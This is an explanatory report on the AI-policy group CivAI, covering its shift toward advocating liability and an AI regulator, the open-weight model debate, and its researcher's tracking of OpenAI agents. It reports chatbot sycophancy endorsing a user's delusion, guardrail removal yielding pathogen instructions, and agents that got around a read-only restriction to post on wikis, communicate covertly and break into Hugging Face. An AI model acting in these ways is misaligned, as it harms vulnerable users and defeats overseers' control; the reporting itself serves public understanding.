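The effect on legislation would be much harder to isolate. Besides the 25 state laws on election deepfakes, more than half the states had laws against AI-made intimate images by May 2025. CivAI is known to have shown its work to officials in only a few states, so most of those legislatures probably acted without its help.

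## Public statements, opinion articles and press work

For its first two years, CivAI avoided telling legislators which laws to pass. In October 2024 the magazine Governing reported that the group took no position on specific bills, although it generally supported bipartisan regulation of AI. In May 2025 Hansen and Hiregowdara told Pluribus News that they did not pitch policy solutions and wanted to offer lawmakers a "foundational education" in what AI can do. Hiregowdara hoped that whatever lawmakers did would reflect "the actual present state of the technology rather than some outdated impression of it".

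This restraint had practical advantages. The Trump administration, Republicans in Congress and some governors were warning that state AI laws could stifle innovation and help China, and the tax bill then before the House included a ten-year moratorium on such laws. A group that endorsed a particular bill would have lost part of its audience before its first deepfake demonstration. Opponents of regulation could share Hiregowdara's hope, since they may believe that better-informed lawmakers would pass fewer laws.

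By July 2025, CivAI had moved slightly toward advocating regulation, speaking to The Hill about the need for stronger safeguards and oversight after a series of controversies over the chatbot Grok. The bigger change came that October when, within about a week, Hansen published an article in favor of making AI companies liable for harm and CivAI told NBC News that the US needed an independent AI regulator. By September 2026, CivAI was explaining on national television why regulation was urgent.

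### AI as pollution

In a June 2025 New York Times article about AI and elections, Hansen warned of AI's "pollution of the information ecosystem" and argued that it was corrosive to society. CivAI's election demonstrations address a different worry, that an attacker will aim a particular fake at particular voters. Pollution does harm through the volume of fakes. One fake picture of a candidate may fool nobody, but people who see hundreds of them have to put more effort into checking what is real, and some will stop bothering. In the tax return Hansen had signed two months earlier, CivAI said it wanted AI developers held responsible for this kind of externality.

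CivAI returned to the subject in October, when OpenAI's video generator Sora was in the news. It told the Times that videos were no longer always reliable evidence of actual events, and told France 24 that governments would probably restrict AI likenesses but were unlikely to ban them entirely. By April 2026 the Times was reporting on hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars on social media, similar to what Hansen had described. It is still hard to say how much harm such material does, because people also lose trust in what they see for reasons unrelated to AI.

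### The case for liability

"AI psychosis" is an informal name, not a diagnosis, for delusions that long chatbot conversations seem to reinforce. CivAI had been concerned about the emotional pull of chatbots since at least late 2024, when it told reporters that users spent "many, many hours a day" with companion chatbots such as Character.AI's.

Hansen's Wall Street Journal article, "I Need a Chatbot That Won't Drive Me Crazy", came out in early October 2025. It opens with a man who believed his 83-year-old mother was plotting to assassinate him, according to WGCU's *Chatbots contributing to what's being called AI Psychosis?* (2025). ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy, his instincts were sharp and his vigilance was fully justified. He later killed his mother and then himself.

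The first premise is that chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they flatter and agree with people. This is the easiest part to accept, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with.

Hansen's second premise is that sycophancy pushes naive users toward violence and self-harm. The killing is weaker evidence for this than it first seems. ChatGPT clearly endorsed the man's delusion, but he already had it, and nobody can know what he would have done without a chatbot. When the station interviewed Hansen again that December, it described the danger as one for people predisposed to mental illness (WGCU's *The concerning rise of “AI Psychosis”* (2025)). CivAI said in that interview that the problem was very possibly "vastly underreported". It may well be, since families rarely see chat logs. But the rise in news stories, which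 CivAI also mentioned, could partly reflect more chatbot users or greater interest from journalists.

The third premise is about competition. CivAI's home page promotes the article under the title "AI Psychosis Is a Race to the Bottom". In such a race, each company would prefer a safer product but fears losing customers to a rival with a less safe one. Some evidence supports this fear. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced a model that many users had grown attached to with GPT-5, which was less flattering. Users complained, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers.

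Hansen concluded that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause if they don't take adequate precautions. This resembles ordinary negligence law and is milder than strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. By November 2025, families had filed several lawsuits under existing negligence and product liability law, alleging that chatbots had encouraged minors to die by suicide or given them instructions.

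Liability would work against a race to the bottom because it would make careless products more expensive for every competitor at once. The sums would have to be large, though, since OpenAI expected about $20 billion in revenue for 2025 and an occasional settlement wouldn't change much. A company that fears lawsuits might also stop its chatbot from discussing distress at all, which would leave some people who had nobody else to talk to worse off. The effect of liability therefore depends largely on which precautions courts would accept as adequate.

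### The call for a regulator

The NBC News story of October 10, 2025 was about bypassing ChatGPT's safety systems to get weapons instructions. CivAI said the US needed an independent regulator to make sure AI companies were preventing catastrophic misuse.

This proposal fills a gap in Hansen's because a regulator can act before harm occurs. The threat of a lawsuit is a poor defense against the worst outcomes, since a lawsuit comes after the harm and no AI company could pay for the damage of a pandemic. In its short summary of the comment, CivAI doesn't say what powers the regulator should have. These could range from only reading companies' safety reports to blocking releases.

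None of this strictly contradicts the founders' statement to Pluribus News that they didn't pitch policies to lawmakers. They could still give neutral briefings while arguing for liability in a newspaper. Tax law allows this too, since recommending a general kind of policy in an article usually doesn't count as lobbying. But legislative staff read newspapers, and a skeptical staffer now has more reason to ask which demonstrations CivAI chose to leave out, even if everything it shows is real.

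### Jobs and older people

Hansen was more cautious about employment. In December 2025 he told S&P Global that AI could already automate much entry-level work but that technical hurdles were delaying widespread adoption. For example, an AI model may be able to draft a junior analyst's report long before the employer has connected it to the right files and found someone to check its work. CivAI kept to this distinction in March 2026, when it was asked on a podcast whether AI was to blame for 12,000 job cuts. It said that AI would automate jobs on a very large scale but that the impact most likely hadn't begun. In December it had described the impact as just beginning, so it seems to have been unsure about the timing.

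Hiregowdara has stated fewer opinions in public than Hansen. On July 8, 2026, he was the guest on a 31-minute episode of the podcast *In Clear Terms with AARP California*. AARP lists the subjects as AI, scams and how older adults can use AI confidently. The last subject fits his remark about outdated impressions, since someone who has only heard about voice cloning may avoid AI altogether and miss its useful parts. Three of the first four episodes of the podcast's 2026 season dealt with scams, so its listeners probably already knew about the dangers.

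### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 CivAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". More than 40 organizations signed, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Common Cause California, a sponsor of CivAI's Sacramento briefing, also signed.

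This is the kind of bipartisanship CivAI favored in 2024, but a union worried about its members' jobs and a church group worried about children can both want humans in charge and still disagree about almost every bill. Pause AI, which wants companies to temporarily stop developing the most powerful systems, also signed, but CivAI's signature doesn't mean that CivAI wants a pause.

### Open-weight models

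CivAI's second Wall Street Journal article, "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster", appeared on August 11, 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and alter it. CivAI says the article argued for policies to mitigate the risks from powerful open-weight models.

CivAI's press page doesn't name the article's author. Andrew Yoon, CivAI's head of research, is a plausible candidate because he had been testing open-weight models. He told a Chinese one whose guardrails had been removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. MacCarthy (2026) described the test in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, two days after CivAI's article came out.

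The test shows that the altered model no longer refuses such requests, but not whether its answer was good. Guardrails can sometimes be removed within minutes, and in September CivAI commented to TechCrunch on a company whose business was removing them.

A debate over open-weight AI models was already under way in Washington that summer. Some administration officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned against these restrictions. The administration then set up a voluntary safety review for AI models, which apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy.

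The industry's case for open weights is mostly economic. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft (2026) published in nearly the same words, argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Both companies also expect more competition, and Microsoft adds that customers are less likely to become locked in to one provider. A county with a small budget, the sort of user CivAI wrote its first toolkit for, could run an open model on its own machines and keep residents' data there. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both gain if more people use open models.

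None of this answers the worry about a pandemic. The Washington Examiner's *The 'dangerous' AI models are the ones saving us* comes closer on security. It argues that people defending companies and hospitals against cyberattacks increasingly choose open models without guardrails, and that limiting these models would be a serious mistake. A model with guardrails can presumably mistake a defender's questions about an attack for an attacker's. Removing guardrails therefore has legitimate uses, but the argument is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, where few defenders need a model that will help anyone make a virus.

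AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* also opposes restrictions, arguing that rules which limit open development should rest on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. Yoon's single test wouldn't meet that standard. The article points out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report found wide disagreement among experts about losing control of advanced AI. But if the evidence arrives after a model's release, nobody can recall the model.

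Anthropic, which sells closed models, accepts that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because developers can hardly monitor them and can't withdraw them. It still argues against banning American businesses from using them, and says the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its military and security services.

MacCarthy also opposes a general ban. He wants open and closed models to go through the same risk reviews, with a ban on those that fail. Americans mostly get open models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, and US law can reach all of these. Banning a failed model would therefore keep it away from most ordinary companies, but would do less to stop a determined attacker who already has a copy, like the one in CivAI's pandemic example. MacCarthy acknowledges that US law can't easily reach foreign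 companies and servers, and proposes cooperation with China.

Hansen's liability rule is also harder to apply to open models. The company behind a chatbot controls what it does from day to day. But if a stranger removes the safeguards from an open model and someone else misuses the result, a court would have to decide whether the original developer should have expected that.

### Finding OpenAI's agents

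On September 4, 2026, researchers reported that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had turned a German-language wiki into a message board for cheating on tests. OpenAI had kept the incident secret. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably given the agents difficult research questions and let them read the web but not post to it. The agents got around this restriction by exploiting old wikis and other sites where non-standard commands could change a page.

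Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported more such sites in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, which reviewed findings from six sets of investigators, including Yoon. He had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July. He said the problem was "somewhat larger than we thought it was" and that there was almost certainly more that nobody knew about.

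Reuters describes the investigators' methods together and doesn't say which ones Yoon used. Many investigators took strings of data from the German wiki and looked for identical strings that had appeared on other sites around the same time. Some matched usernames, or searched for messages about the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. A few traced activity to internet addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. An identical long string is good evidence that two messages have the same source, but an Azure address is weak evidence by itself because many other companies use Azure.

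Sydney Von Arx, whose group had discovered the use of the German wiki, reported credible finds on 23 new sites, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff reported at least 10. Satter and Seetharaman could not verify every claim, but everyone they spoke to agreed there were more than 10. The University of Toronto, whose link shortener was on the investigators' lists, said after publication that OpenAI had contacted it about possible activity there.

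The behavior fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of the sites volunteers were finding held only a few posts, and that much of the volunteers' work had not been independently confirmed. OpenAI said it had not identified other activity as severe or extensive as its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face.

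Yoon was helping to establish what some AI agents had already done. This was a new kind of work for CivAI, whose demonstrations show what AI could do. Five other investigators or groups had similar findings, so the story would probably have come out without him, but his count made it harder to dismiss their findings as mistakes.

CivAI appeared on NBC's Meet the Press Now on September 14. The headline quoted an "AI researcher" who said that regulation "couldn't be more urgent" and should have happened "last year". CivAI doesn't name the guest, but the description fits Yoon better than either founder. In other interviews that summer, CivAI blamed the recent incidents on competition pushing companies to cut corners on safety. Hansen had made the same argument about flattering chatbots a year earlier. CivAI also told a trade publication that reporting incidents would not be enough to stop AI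 systems from misbehaving.

### A surge in press coverage

CivAI's press page lists 118 items from January 2024 to November 2026, and more than a third of them date from the last five months.

| Period | Items | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 30 | 2.5 |
| January–June 2026 | 16 | 2.7 |
| July–November 2026 | 43 | 8.6 |

The totals include three of CivAI's own press releases, two from 2024 and one from 2025, and its two Wall Street Journal articles. A passing quote counts as much as a feature about the group, so the totals are a better measure of how often journalists contacted CivAI than of how many people it reached.

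News events probably explain most of the jump. At least ten of the 43 recent items are about AI agents misbehaving or escaping their test environments, and reporters needed people outside the AI companies to explain the incidents. CivAI had also become willing to comment on subjects far from its demonstrations, including chip export controls and whether to put data centers in space.

About half of the listed items from 2024 are about elections, but none of those from July to November 2026 are, even though the US held midterm elections that November.

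CivAI usually credits these comments to "CivAI" without naming a speaker. The only one of the 118 entries that names a staff member is for Hiregowdara's appearance on the AARP podcast.
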